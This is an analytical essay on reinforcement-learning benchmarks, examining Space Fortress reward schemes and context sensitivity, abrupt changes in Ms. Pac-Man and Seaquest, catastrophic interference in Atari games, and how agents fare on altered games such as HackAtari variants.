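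Rescaling the rewards made things worse. A fortress is worth 50 missiles in the game's own points but only 20 in the training rewards, because the researchers reduced the fortress reward from 100 to 1 and the missile penalty only from 2 to 0.05. A penalty of 0.02 would have kept the original proportions, and the first fortress would then have been worth about 0.27.

So an agent that stops firing under the default scheme is close to optimal for the objective it was given. Agarwal and colleagues report that PPO and A2C did stop firing, and attribute this to the immediate penalty for each shot. If these agents never fired, their negative scores must come from lost ships, at 100 points each. That comes to about 25 ships a game for PPO in Autoturn, or one every seven seconds, and 53 in Youturn. These agents had not learned to fly safely, a failure unrelated to the switch in firing strategy.

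Finding the reward by chance was also close to impossible in Autoturn. An agent that picks one of the three actions at random has a (2/3)⁷ chance, about 6%, of going seven steps without firing. It would need nine such gaps in a row to bring v to 10, which happens about once in a hundred billion tries. Agents don't explore completely at random once training has started, but the default rewards did not encourage them to fire slowly. This is an ordinary sparse-reward problem that would also exist in a game that needed ten slow hits and nothing else.

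### The agents could see the context

The main context in Space Fortress isn't latent, although the workshop abstract mentions "latent contexts". The bar on the screen shows v, and the agent receives the screen as input. García Cazorla made this point shortly after the May paper came out, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Space Fortress* (2018), a master's thesis written with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. According to the thesis, the only relevant information missing from the screen is how fast the agent has been firing.

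The firing pace is partly hidden from the agent. The four images it receives span only 100 milliseconds, so they can't directly show whether the last shot was 200 or 300 milliseconds ago. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the task partially observed, and the recurrent network has an advantage because it can keep track of time. Since the game combines a visible context with hidden timing, an agent could fail because of either one.

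The version of PPO without memory helps to separate them. It can count or time its own shots only from what the four images contain. With eased rewards, it still destroyed 40 or 41 fortresses per game, nearly as many as the version with memory. For each one, it had to switch to rapid fire at about the right moment and then switch back.

The trained agent can't have used the reward to decide when to switch, because PPO's network receives only the images as input, and rewards only affect how its weights change during training. The agent must have told the two contexts apart using the bar or something else on the screen that goes along with it. Agarwal and colleagues' best result is therefore fairly direct evidence that an agent with a standard network can read this context.

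The missing clock mattered less than one might expect. The four images must have contained some usable information about time, because the agent did much better than it could have by firing at random intervals. An agent that read the bar perfectly but couldn't tell the time would fire with the same probability at every step while v was below 10. If it fired often, it would keep resetting v by accident, and if it fired rarely, it would run out of time. Even at the best probability, around one shot in 50 steps, it would destroy about five fortresses a game. The actual agent destroyed eight times as many.

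In May, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that four images are enough for an agent to partially learn the firing strategy. García Cazorla's more specific explanation is that the agent can see missiles still in flight. Until a missile reaches the fortress, its distance from the ship shows how long ago it was fired. How well the agent can time its shots this way depends on how long missiles take to arrive, which neither paper reports.

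Whether the experiments support the charge of "context insensitivity" depends on what the term means. They are consistent with the agents having trouble discovering that a visible cue mattered, but PPO's results contradict the stronger claim that the algorithms can't identify the cue or act on it. The September paper's phrase "inability to identify these critical points" is closer to the stronger claim.

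### The bonus in the May experiments

The May paper contains the experiment that best supports the researchers' case. They had already found a reward scheme that worked, combining a reward for increases in v, a bonus of 2 for destroying the fortress and a missile penalty cut to 0.05. They then removed these changes one at a time and retrained PPO with the recurrent network.

| Modification removed | Autoturn score (fortresses) | Youturn score (fortresses) |
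|---|---|---|
| None | 2,732 (44) | 993 (30) |
| Bonus for destroying the fortress | −1,452 (0.33) | −1,493 (0.39) |
| Reward for increases in v | −2,442 (0) | −4,896 (0) |
| Smaller missile penalty | −5,470 (0) | −5,700 (0) |

The last two failures are easy to explain without assuming that the agent cannot read context. Removing the reward for increases in v returns the agent to a sparse-reward problem. The effect of keeping the original missile penalty of 2 is less obvious. The researchers clip all negative rewards to −1, so each missile carries the same penalty as losing the ship, and a successful slow hit earns 1 and loses 1. The agent's net gain would be only about 1 for each fortress, after twelve well-timed shots.

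Without the bonus, the agent learned to fly, aim, dodge shells and fire slowly enough to avoid resetting v. But it didn't discover the rapid double shot, although Agarwal and colleagues had rewarded every step leading up to it. If v stops at 10, as the September paper states, the agent had a strong incentive to switch. Each new fortress would have brought another ten points, about 600 over a game, while continued slow fire would only have lost points for missiles. An agent that kept firing slowly under those conditions was failing to respond to the context, and the incentives couldn't explain why.

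The score of about −1,450 implies that the agent fired more than 700 missiles in a game, and the researchers attribute the negative score to missile penalties. But under the default rewards, agents had learned to stop firing because of the same penalty of 0.05, so it is unclear why this agent kept firing for nearly three minutes if its hits had stopped earning points. The May paper describes the fortress as vulnerable when v is 10 *or more*, which suggests that v may have kept rising with slow hits in that version. If so, each hit still earned a point, and slow fire was nearly as good as switching, as it was under the dense scheme in September. This is only an inference from the scores and the wording, and the published code should settle it.

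Scores also changed considerably between the May and September papers for reasons unrelated to context. In May, A3C, the asynchronous relative of A2C, averaged 1,873 in Autoturn and destroyed 38 fortresses per game. In September, A2C with almost the same rewards averaged −1,641 and destroyed 3. PPO with memory rose from 993 to 2,356 in Youturn. The researchers changed some training settings between the papers, and neither paper gives the number of training runs behind each score, so we can't separate the effect of the settings from luck. They describe extensive tuning for PPO and A2C but none for Rainbow, which makes Rainbow's poor results hard to interpret.

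Another result from May suggests that flying was a bigger obstacle than context in Youturn. The rule for switching is the same in both versions, but the agent doesn't have to aim in Autoturn. PPO with memory scored 2,732 in Autoturn and only 993 in Youturn. When Agarwal and colleagues took the agent trained on Autoturn, replaced the final layer that chooses actions, and continued training it in Youturn, the Youturn score rose to 2,403. The same procedure raised the score of the agent without memory from 947 to 1,951. An agent that had learned when to switch in Autoturn could apply that in Youturn.

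### Changing the time interval

To test whether agents had developed a sense of time, Agarwal and colleagues changed the critical interval from 250 milliseconds to 125, 400 or 600. They started each new agent with the weights of a PPO agent without memory that had trained in Youturn at 250 milliseconds, and compared its learning with that of an agent trained from scratch. The old weights helped at first, but learning soon levelled off, and the final scores were much lower than at 250 milliseconds.

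A longer interval also lowers the maximum possible score. Under the same assumptions as before, a player who must wait more than 400 milliseconds between slow shots can fire only once every 13 steps. That player can destroy about 36 fortresses in a game, compared with 58 at the original 250 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds, the limit is about 25 fortresses, and the maximum score is about 1,900, down from 4,400 at 250. So even an agent with a perfect sense of time would score much lower at 600 milliseconds than at 250. A fair comparison would divide each score by the maximum for its interval.

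The test also used a network that could judge time only from four images. At 600 milliseconds, the agent has to wait more than 18 steps, and any missile in flight may have reached the fortress long before then. If this agent failed, it may have lacked the information to judge time, and the recurrent version of PPO would have been a better test of a sense of time.

Another limitation is that the researchers kept the decision rate at 30 per second. They wanted agents to understand time independently of how fast they make decisions, but at a fixed rate an agent could do well by counting steps. Changing the frame rate while keeping the interval at 250 milliseconds would have tested that understanding more directly.

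### A plain DQN that learned to switch

García Cazorla's thesis, which started independently of the work at Carnegie Mellon, used a different version of Space Fortress, with mines that chase the ship and no walls. The fortress began with ten lives and lost one to each slow hit. Taking the last life required a double shot within 250 milliseconds, and firing fast before the fortress was down to one life restored all ten.

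The agent received a list of numbers instead of images. The list contained positions, angles and speeds, the number of steps since the agent's last shot, and the number of lives the fortress had left, so it included the context and timing information missing from the images. García Cazorla then compared a sparse reward scheme with a dense one, using five training runs of 25 million steps for each agent.

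With dense rewards, a basic DQN won 98% of its games by the end of training, even though the network had no memory and the game required it to reverse its strategy at the last life. The dense scheme gave 1 point for a slow hit only before the fortress became vulnerable, and 5 points for destroying it, so the agent could not keep collecting rewards by firing slowly. With sparse rewards, DQN did not destroy the fortress in any of the five runs. It learned to do nothing and accept the small time penalty.

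The observations and rules were the same in both cases. With sparse rewards, the agent failed because it couldn't find the reward, not because it couldn't see the context, which was always in its input. This result doesn't directly apply to the Carnegie Mellon agents, which had to learn from images, but it shows that a sharp reversal of strategy doesn't by itself stop an ordinary algorithm from learning.

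García Cazorla also tested hierarchical DQN, in which one network chooses a goal, such as "double shoot", and a second network learns the actions that achieve it. With sparse rewards, it learned to destroy fortresses in two of five runs. According to the thesis, this was the first agent to learn the game from sparse rewards, but the designer had supplied the goals, including the two firing modes the game requires. The agent still had to learn when to use each mode.

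One of the hierarchical agents looks insensitive to context. It trained with the dense rewards, and its goals included hitting the fortress once and hitting it twice in quick succession. Early in training it often tried the double hit before the fortress was vulnerable, and lost 5 points each time. Because of these penalties, it soon learned a negative value for the double hit in almost every state, including those where it was the right choice. The agent nearly stopped using that goal. It won only 49% of its games, which it did by misusing another goal, "hit mine", to fire quickly.

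This agent had the number of lives in its input and could in principle have learned that the double hit was good at one life and bad at ten. But it rarely encountered the situation that called for the double hit, so its experience was too lopsided to learn this. García Cazorla suggests changing the goals or reducing the penalty, which might well fix the problem. Still, lopsided experience is a plausible reason that visible, abrupt changes could cause trouble for value-based agents such as DQN, and it is a more precise hypothesis than "context insensitivity". If this hypothesis is right, the difficulty should also grow as the context becomes rarer, which researchers could test by varying how many slow hits the fortress requires.

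### Newer agents

Agarwal, Hope and Sycara published the environment and the code for all three algorithms, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer agents. The scores in the table above date from 2018 and don't show how an agent with better memory or exploration would do with the default rewards.

Psychologists still use the game. In *I think, therefore I hit*, a 2026 study that relates brain recordings to performance on complex tasks, participants played six two-minute games of a version with mines and bonuses.

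## Do Atari games already contain such changes?

Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, which Agarwal and colleagues named as partial exceptions, are good games for testing their complaint. If these games do contain abrupt changes, the ALE's problem might be that researchers can't vary the changes or tell from the score how an agent handles them, rather than that the changes are missing.

### Ghosts that become edible

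In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets for points and loses a life by touching a ghost. Eating a power pellet turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them for extra points. *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017) describes this as a switch between play styles, driven mostly by risk.

The end of the blue phase is more dangerous than the start. An agent that keeps fleeing after eating a power pellet only misses some points, but one that keeps chasing after the ghosts return to normal loses a life. The end of the phase is therefore an abrupt change in the full sense. It is also visible, because the ghosts change colour.

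Early agents had little reason to hunt ghosts. DQN clipped its rewards, so a ghost, worth at least 100 points according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), earned it no more than a pellet worth 25. The paper replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which trains on the real rewards and keeps rescaling the network's targets to a standard size. In tests on Double DQN, a close relative of DQN, the agent valued ghosts no more than pellets when rewards were clipped, but with Pop-Art it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Clipping had removed much of the reason to switch to hunting, as the dense rewards did in Space Fortress.

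A single score for the whole suite would hardly have revealed this. Across 57 games, the median difference between the two agents' normalised scores was only 0.4%, because Pop-Art helped in some games and hurt in others. Later large agents, including Agent57, mostly train on unclipped rewards using what *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls target compression instead of Pop-Art. With this method, the network learns a squashed version of each expected return.

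A good score doesn't prove that an agent responds to the ghosts' state, either. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) studied a DQN agent that played the related game Pac-Man very well. The agent collected the four bonus items that make the ghosts vulnerable at very specific times and in a fixed order, and the paper concluded that it had learned a policy based on location, much as in a maze problem. The same approach could also have worked in Ms. Pac-Man. Random idle moves didn't vary the start of that game because, as *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, it opens with an inactive period longer than the longest delay.

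### An oxygen supply that runs out

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots sharks and enemy submarines and picks up divers. Its oxygen falls at a constant rate, and it has to surface before the tank is empty. The result of surfacing depends on how many divers are on board.

| Divers on board | Result of surfacing |
|---|---|
| None | The player loses a life |
| One to five | The oxygen refills and one diver is gone |
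| Six | The oxygen refills, and the player earns points for the divers and for any oxygen left |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) turns this into two formal rules. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface while it has enough oxygen and no diver. In the paper's experiments, a separate program overrides the agent only when the agent's action would break a rule.

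In Seaquest, the need for air builds up gradually and the player can watch it on a bar, but the effect of surfacing changes in a single step. A submarine that surfaces with one diver gets air and loses the diver, and if it dives and surfaces again without picking up another, it loses a life. Zahavy and colleagues note that only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, so two almost identical screens can require opposite actions.

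They also looked at whether DQN had learned this. They recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and mapped the states so that those the network represented similarly lay close together. The map separated high oxygen from low, and states with a diver from states without. Without a diver, the agent rose to just below the surface as its oxygen fell and stayed there shooting. With a diver, it usually kept shooting until the oxygen was critical and then went up to refill, although it sometimes surfaced too early.

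So the agent detected the switch and mostly acted on it. It still scored only about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. It never carried more than two divers, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the delay between collecting divers and being rewarded for them, and to the clipping of the bonus. This evidence comes from inspecting one agent's map by eye, but it suggests that planning was a bigger problem than handling context.

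Surfacing was a "minor part" of the game for DQN, which scored mostly by shooting, but an expert's score depends heavily on when to surface. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page in the ALE documentation, an enemy is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50. A first trip with six divers therefore brings 300 points, as much as 15 kills, plus the oxygen bonus. The values rise with each successful trip, up to 90 for an enemy and 1,000 for a diver. Six divers then bring 6,000 points, as much as about 67 kills.

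Researchers still use Seaquest to test how agents choose between skills. An appendix to *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) lists surfacing at the right moment as one of four core skills. The hand-written reward for this skill is 2 for surfacing with six divers and 0.5 for surfacing when oxygen is low. The agent receives the 0.5 even if it has no diver on board and loses a life by surfacing.

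The claim that researchers can't vary these features is better supported. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page, version 0.6.0 of the ALE added game modes and difficulty levels, which created many new variants of the games. But Seaquest has only one mode and two difficulty levels, and its page lists no setting for the oxygen supply or the number of divers.

### Restarting an agent where it stalled

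Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest are two hand-picked examples. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, asking whether a single game can affect a learning agent the way several tasks would. Catastrophic interference, in which learning one thing damages what a network has already learned, was familiar from networks trained on one task after another, but most researchers had treated an Atari game as one task.

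They began with Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and moves from room to room. Their agent was Rainbow with an extra reward for exploring. It quickly reached about 6,600 points, and neither longer training nor a larger network raised its score. Its replay buffer, the store of past experience from which it learns, already contained events from beyond that point, but the agent hadn't managed to learn from them.

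Fedus and colleagues then copied the agent and started each of the copy's episodes from the position where the original had stalled. The copy, which they called the Memento agent, had its own weights, so nothing it learned about the later rooms could damage the original's play in the earlier ones. It reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum of 14,500 points. An agent that started from the same position with random weights also got past the plateau quickly.

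To repeat this across the ALE, they chose each starting position automatically. They took an episode from the trained agent's replay buffer and started at the earliest moment when the score reached its maximum. The table gives the median change across games relative to the standard agent.

| Agent | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, restarted from one position | +25.0% |
| Rainbow, restarted from several positions with the top score | +11.9% |
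| DQN, restarted from one position | +17% |
| Rainbow, trained for 400 million frames instead of 200 million | +3.3% |
| Rainbow, double network capacity | +7.4% |

The restarted Rainbow improved in 75% of games and the restarted DQN in 73.8%. The controls matter because a restarted agent has had twice as much training and uses two networks instead of one, but neither advantage comes close to explaining the gain. The 7.4% gain from double capacity is uncertain, since a caption in the paper's appendix reports no median gain. The restarted agent also needed only 5 million frames to match what the standard agent gained from 200 million extra frames.

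Most failures to improve came from bad starting positions, such as ones the player could not escape. This would explain why more games improved when the agent started from several positions. The median gain was smaller, however, because the agent had more situations to master.

### Why one part of a game helps or harms another

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference directly. For each game, they treated all moments with the same score as one context. They trained the network on experience from one context and measured how its prediction error, the gap between its estimate and the target it moves towards, changed in every other context. They held the targets fixed so that any change in error came from the learning step. The result is a table with a row for each training context and a column for each test context.

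In Pong, training on any context reduced prediction errors in almost all contexts. Q*bert looked similar, except that training on later contexts consistently made predictions worse for the opening. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any one of the first five contexts, which cover events such as taking the first key and leaving the first room, reduced errors in that context and increased them in the other four. Breakout also showed interference, and training on later contexts harmed predictions for earlier ones more than the reverse.

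A simplified network shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose that the estimate for a state s is a weighted sum w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the screen. A learning step of size α on a state s with error δₛ adds αδₛφ(s) to the weights. For another state u, the error then becomes

δᵤ − α δₛ (φ(s)·φ(u))

If α(φ(s)·φ(u)) is 0.1 and δₛ is 1, the step on s raises the network's estimate for u by 0.1. An estimate for u that was 0.5 too low is then 0.4 too low, one that was correct is 0.1 too high, and one that was 0.5 too high is 0.6 too high. So when two states share features, a step on one helps the other if both need corrections in the same direction, and harms it if the other needs no correction or an opposite one.

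Pong plays the same way at every score, so a correction learned at one score is usually right at the next. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rooms share ladders, platforms and the explorer, but the useful actions differ from room to room. Zahavy and colleagues found that in Breakout, DQN first dug a tunnel through the bricks on the left and then tried to keep the ball above them, so the same ball position could have quite different values at different stages of a game that looks uniform. The simplified network also suggests why later contexts did more damage. An agent that has practised the opening for longer has mostly correct estimates there, and changing a correct estimate can only make it worse.

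Experience replay should limit forgetting by mixing old and new experience, but it mixed them badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Fedus and colleagues found that Rainbow, which replays surprising events more often, trained almost entirely on the first context at the start, then on all of them, and later mostly on the last, before it began to oscillate. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an agent learning simulated parking tasks one after another kept its old skills only while enough old experience remained in its replay buffer.

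### Interference is not a failure to notice

The restart experiment leaves some room for other explanations. A restarted agent skips every danger in the early game, while the standard agent must survive the opening each time before it can practise the later game. Longer training doesn't control for this. A better control would be one network that practises from both starting positions, but Fedus and colleagues did not report one. The problem was access to the later game if that network also got past the plateau, and interference if it forgot the opening. In Montezuma's Revenge the error measurements favour interference, but the team published such measurements for only four games.

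They tested whether long training had destroyed the original network's ability to learn. For Rainbow, a copy with the old weights did slightly better than a fresh network, which is hard to explain if it had. For DQN, the fresh network did slightly better, so some loss of plasticity is possible there.

The larger gap is between their contexts and the kind this debate is about. They call score an imperfect proxy, and it can mark a change that doesn't matter or miss one that does. Each point in Pong starts a new score context, although the best way to play stays the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, two moments with the same score can differ in whether a power pellet is in effect. The displayed score may also make the agent react to a change that should make no difference. Breakout has two screens of bricks, and the second differs from the first only in the score on display. Zahavy and colleagues found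 that DQN's estimates depended on the score's pixels, and suspected that this was why agents stalled at around 450 points, soon after clearing the first screen.

An agent can also notice a switch but play badly afterwards because later training has overwritten what it knew, or it may have kept its skills but missed the cue. A restart can't distinguish these cases when the change happens only once in a game, because an agent that starts after the switch has nothing left to notice. A restart would be a better test in Space Fortress, where the two ways of firing alternate and a restarted agent would still need both.

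Interference may still explain why some agents seem insensitive to context, such as García Cazorla's agent that gave up the double shot. The simplified network predicts this behaviour when most of the experience comes from one context.

### What later work adds

Research from 2026 supports the idea that learning in one part of an environment can damage learning in another, although these studies do not repeat the restart experiment on Atari. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), PPO learned to cross Four Rooms, a small maze, but it changed its policy using early value estimates that were still badly wrong. The estimates were too high in rarely visited regions. The policy there got worse and the agent began to avoid those regions, so it never gathered the experience that would have corrected the estimates. A method that waited for the estimates to settle before changing the policy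 found the best route. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes a related 2024 finding by Tang and Berseth that unintended changes in value estimates cause unintended changes in the policy, which then disturb the value estimates.

Plateaus could instead come from noisier learning steps. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026), a study of an agent that plays a card game, found that each learning step becomes noisier as the agent gets more skilled, so steps of the usual size waste information and damage the network. This would also explain why Fedus and colleagues found that longer training with the same settings helps little, so we can't tell from the plateau alone which explanation is right.

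A long and varied game does not always cause interference. *ASH* (2026) describes an agent that learned the role-playing game Pokémon Emerald while playing it. When the researchers ran its final version from the beginning for 1.3 million steps, it had not forgotten the early stages and, averaged over four runs, passed them faster than it had while learning. It is unclear how such cases differ from Montezuma's Revenge. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relation between forgetting and task similarity as an open problem that nobody has quantified in reinforcement learning.

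### Absent, or only unmeasured?

The September 2018 claim that the ALE misses abrupt, context-dependent shifts is literally wrong, because Ms. Pac-Man has one at the end of every blue phase. The weaker January 2019 wording, that such benchmarks do not emphasise these shifts, is fair. However, both example games show their context on the screen, so neither is a counterexample to the complaint where the context is latent.

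The main problem with visible changes is that their effect can't be seen in the score. Better reporting could partly fix this. Zahavy and colleagues extracted the oxygen level, the number of divers and whether the ghosts were vulnerable from the emulator's output. Researchers could use the same information to report how many lives an agent loses just after the ghosts become dangerous again, or how often it surfaces without a diver.

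Work on coding agents shows the value of such a breakdown. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes an agent whose reward fell by about ten points out of a hundred on tasks that had dropped out of its training mix. The running statistic covered only the tasks still in use, so the researchers found the drop by retesting the old tasks. Part of the drop occurred because the agent more often ended in an invalid format or ran out of room, not because it had become worse at fixing bugs.

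Better reporting would still not let researchers control the changes. To find out how much of an agent's trouble in Ms. Pac-Man comes from the switch, a researcher would need a matched version in which the ghosts never change, or change twice as often. The ALE's own settings for the game were not built for that, so someone has to alter the game itself.

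## Do agents trained on Atari cope when the game is altered afterwards?

Researchers can alter an Atari game by using the mode and difficulty switches that came with the original console or by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. In either case, they usually run a zero-shot test, in which the agent trains on the ordinary game and then plays the altered one with its weights frozen.

### The console's own switches

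In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) published the first results on the modes and difficulty levels that Machado and colleagues had added to the ALE. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then had it play 100 episodes of each of nine altered versions. For comparison, they trained a fresh DQN on each altered version for as many frames. The table gives average scores over five runs.

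| Altered version | DQN trained on the default game | The same, with regularisation | DQN trained on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, heavier and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same, and a collision costs all progress | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Hero, starting at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 |
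| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, aliens invisible until hit | 179 | 290 | 518 |

Performance carried over best in Breakout, where an agent trained with visible bricks scored nearly two thirds as much on invisible bricks as an agent trained on them. This is roughly what one would expect, since a player who follows the ball doesn't need to see the bricks. In Hero, almost no performance carried over. The agent could reach level 3 or 4 from the start of the game but did badly when it started at level 5, which adds few new mechanics. Farebrother and colleagues suspected that it had memorised routes.

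In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and "go up and avoid the cars" works in every version. Repeating the single best action, presumably "up", earned 5.0 and 4.2 points in the two versions with heavier traffic, while the agent that had mastered the default game earned 0.2 and 0.1. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent every 500,000 frames during training and saw its scores in those two versions rise at first, then fall as the policy became more specialised. A single test at the end of training would miss this rise and fall. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on which parts of the screen agents respond to, similarly tests ten agents per algorithm on an altered Breakout after every million training steps.

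To limit the specialisation, Farebrother and colleagues added two standard forms of regularisation. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, so that the network can't depend on a few of them. The other form, ℓ₂ regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights θ to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = DQN's loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Regularisation raised scores in seven of the nine altered versions, but the gains are less certain than that count suggests. The researchers chose λ and the dropout rates by searching on Freeway, the game that improved most consistently. In Freeway's two hardest versions, the regularised agent beat an agent trained from scratch that had barely learned to play. Its scores of 5.8 and 4.4 are about what an agent earns by repeating a single action. In Space Invaders with invisible aliens, the average score of 290 has a standard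 deviation of 258 across runs. Regularisation helped more when the agent continued training in the new version.

*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a new game mode as a slight alteration of colours or shapes, hardly different from the original game. But its experiments let the agent train further before testing it, as do those in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), which uses the modes as a sequence of tasks. An agent can adapt quickly to a change that ruins its play at first, so these results are compatible with failure immediately after the change.

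The larger limitation is that researchers can't choose what the switches change. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) partly gets around this by classifying the versions of three games as combinations of separate factors, such as moving shields, so that researchers can compare versions that differ in only one factor. They still can't add a factor that the cartridge doesn't have.

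### Writing into the game's memory

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered Atari games by overwriting memory cells during play, because the games' source code isn't public. They first worked out which cells hold which properties of the objects on the screen. In Freeway, for example, one group of cells sets the colours of the cars and another controls how they move. Writing zeros into the first group turns every car black.

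Some edits take more detective work. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Writing to one of them has no effect, because the game restores it at the next step, while writing to the other moves the paddle. To make an opponent that stands still after returning the ball, a program repeats this procedure at every step:

1. Read the ball's horizontal speed.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, write the opponent's previous height back into its cell, which cancels any movement.
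3. Otherwise leave the opponent alone.

In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the ball moves as before, and the opponent stops moving only during the half of each rally when its movement doesn't matter. The altered games run about as fast as the originals.

The 2024 release of HackAtari had 50 variants of 16 games. In 2025 the team extended it to more than 224 variants and reported a much larger evaluation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Other groups have since used the suite. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all 25 colour combinations of Breakout, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 games and then tests them on HackAtari variants.

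### How much the agents lost

The 2025 evaluation covers 17 games with one to four variants each. The agents were DQN, two later refinements of it (M-DQN and i-DQN), C51, PPO, IMPALA and several object-based agents, which receive the positions and types of the objects instead of raw pixels. Nearly all had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The team played 30 episodes per configuration and measured the loss as

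change = [(V − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

where S and V are the agent's scores in the original and the variant, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in each. A change of −100% means that the agent is no better than random in the altered game.

The next table shows raw scores before and after the change, for a selection of variants.

| Game and change | C51 | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
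| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, the agent's boxer red | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, enemies removed | 123,623 → 0 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Asterix, "obelix" version | 7,766 → 81,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |

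Every algorithm performed considerably worse on average. IMPALA held up best among those that learn from pixels. The team reports that it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used for the comparison with people, but its interquartile mean across all 17 games stayed above the human reference.

IMPALA scored 0 in the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. These are about a quarter of the 17 games, so the interquartile mean largely leaves them out. The human reference is also a score for the unaltered games. The "obelix" version of Asterix seems to award far more points, since IMPALA's score rose almost seventyfold, so beating the human reference there doesn't mean much.

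It is also unclear why IMPALA did better. The team suggests its learning rule and its many parallel players as likely reasons, but IMPALA also had a larger network than the DQN agents. The paper describes PPO's network in two different ways, one of which matches the kind IMPALA uses. Retraining PPO with each network and testing both versions on the variants would help show whether the algorithm or the network made the difference.

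SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees built on object properties, lost the smallest share of their score, about 20% overall. But they also started from lower scores. In the original Breakout they scored 21 points, while PPO scored 391. Which agent looks best therefore depends on whether one compares scores after the change or the share of the original score each agent kept.

Object-based input gives reliable protection against changes of colour. One agent saw only plain shapes where the objects were, and it scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its boxer was red. But when the two boxers swapped starting positions, that agent fell from 96 to −65, further than PPO playing from pixels, which fell from 99 to 57. (The agents that used such shapes had trained for only 40 million frames.)

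### People and the same changes

To check that the variants weren't simply harder, the team recruited volunteers aged 18 to 73 online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. The study used 15 games with one variant each, and at least eight people played each game.

People's scores rose steeply in 11 games and clearly in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player constantly but raises the reward for robbing a bank. They fell notably in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The team suggests that people may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people made the same kind of mistake as the agents, though their scores fell much less than any agent's. In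 the smaller 2024 study, people also did worse at Boxing when they could punch with only one arm.

The researchers picked variants in which most agents failed and people were expected to cope, so "10 of 15" is a poor guide to how often a random change would hurt IMPALA. Volunteers played the variant last, after about half an hour of practice, and no group played the original a third time to show how much practice alone adds. The volunteers also had an easier test, because they could learn from failed attempts during the 15 minutes while the agents' weights were fixed. These weaknesses probably don't explain the steepest rises. In the 2024 study, scores in Kangaroo went from 2,344 to 12,200 once nothing could kill the player.

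Some of the counts in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* are also inconsistent. The main comparison has 30 variants in the text but 32 in the figure and the appendix. The number of volunteers is 128, 134 or 160, depending on the passage, and the list of "more than 33" games has 32. IMPALA's raw score falls by more than half in nine of the 15 games, and the paper's tenth may come from subtracting the random player's score. These discrepancies don't affect the main result. The paper has apparently not been revised since May 2025.

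### Does a drop reveal a shortcut?

When an agent fails in a harder game, the difficulty may be the cause. The team argues that difficulty can't explain a failure in an altered game that people find no harder. An agent that fails there must have learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, which researchers call shortcut learning.

Pong provides the strongest evidence for this view. The opponent is programmed to move its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent that aims for the opponent's height therefore wins as easily as one that tracks the ball. If the opponent freezes after its shot, an agent that follows the opponent will tend to move to the height where the ball set off, and miss. The group had earlier found the same failure when it hid the opponent altogether, so two separate changes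 suggest that agents rely on the opponent's position. Heat maps of the regions that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent appear to understand the game.

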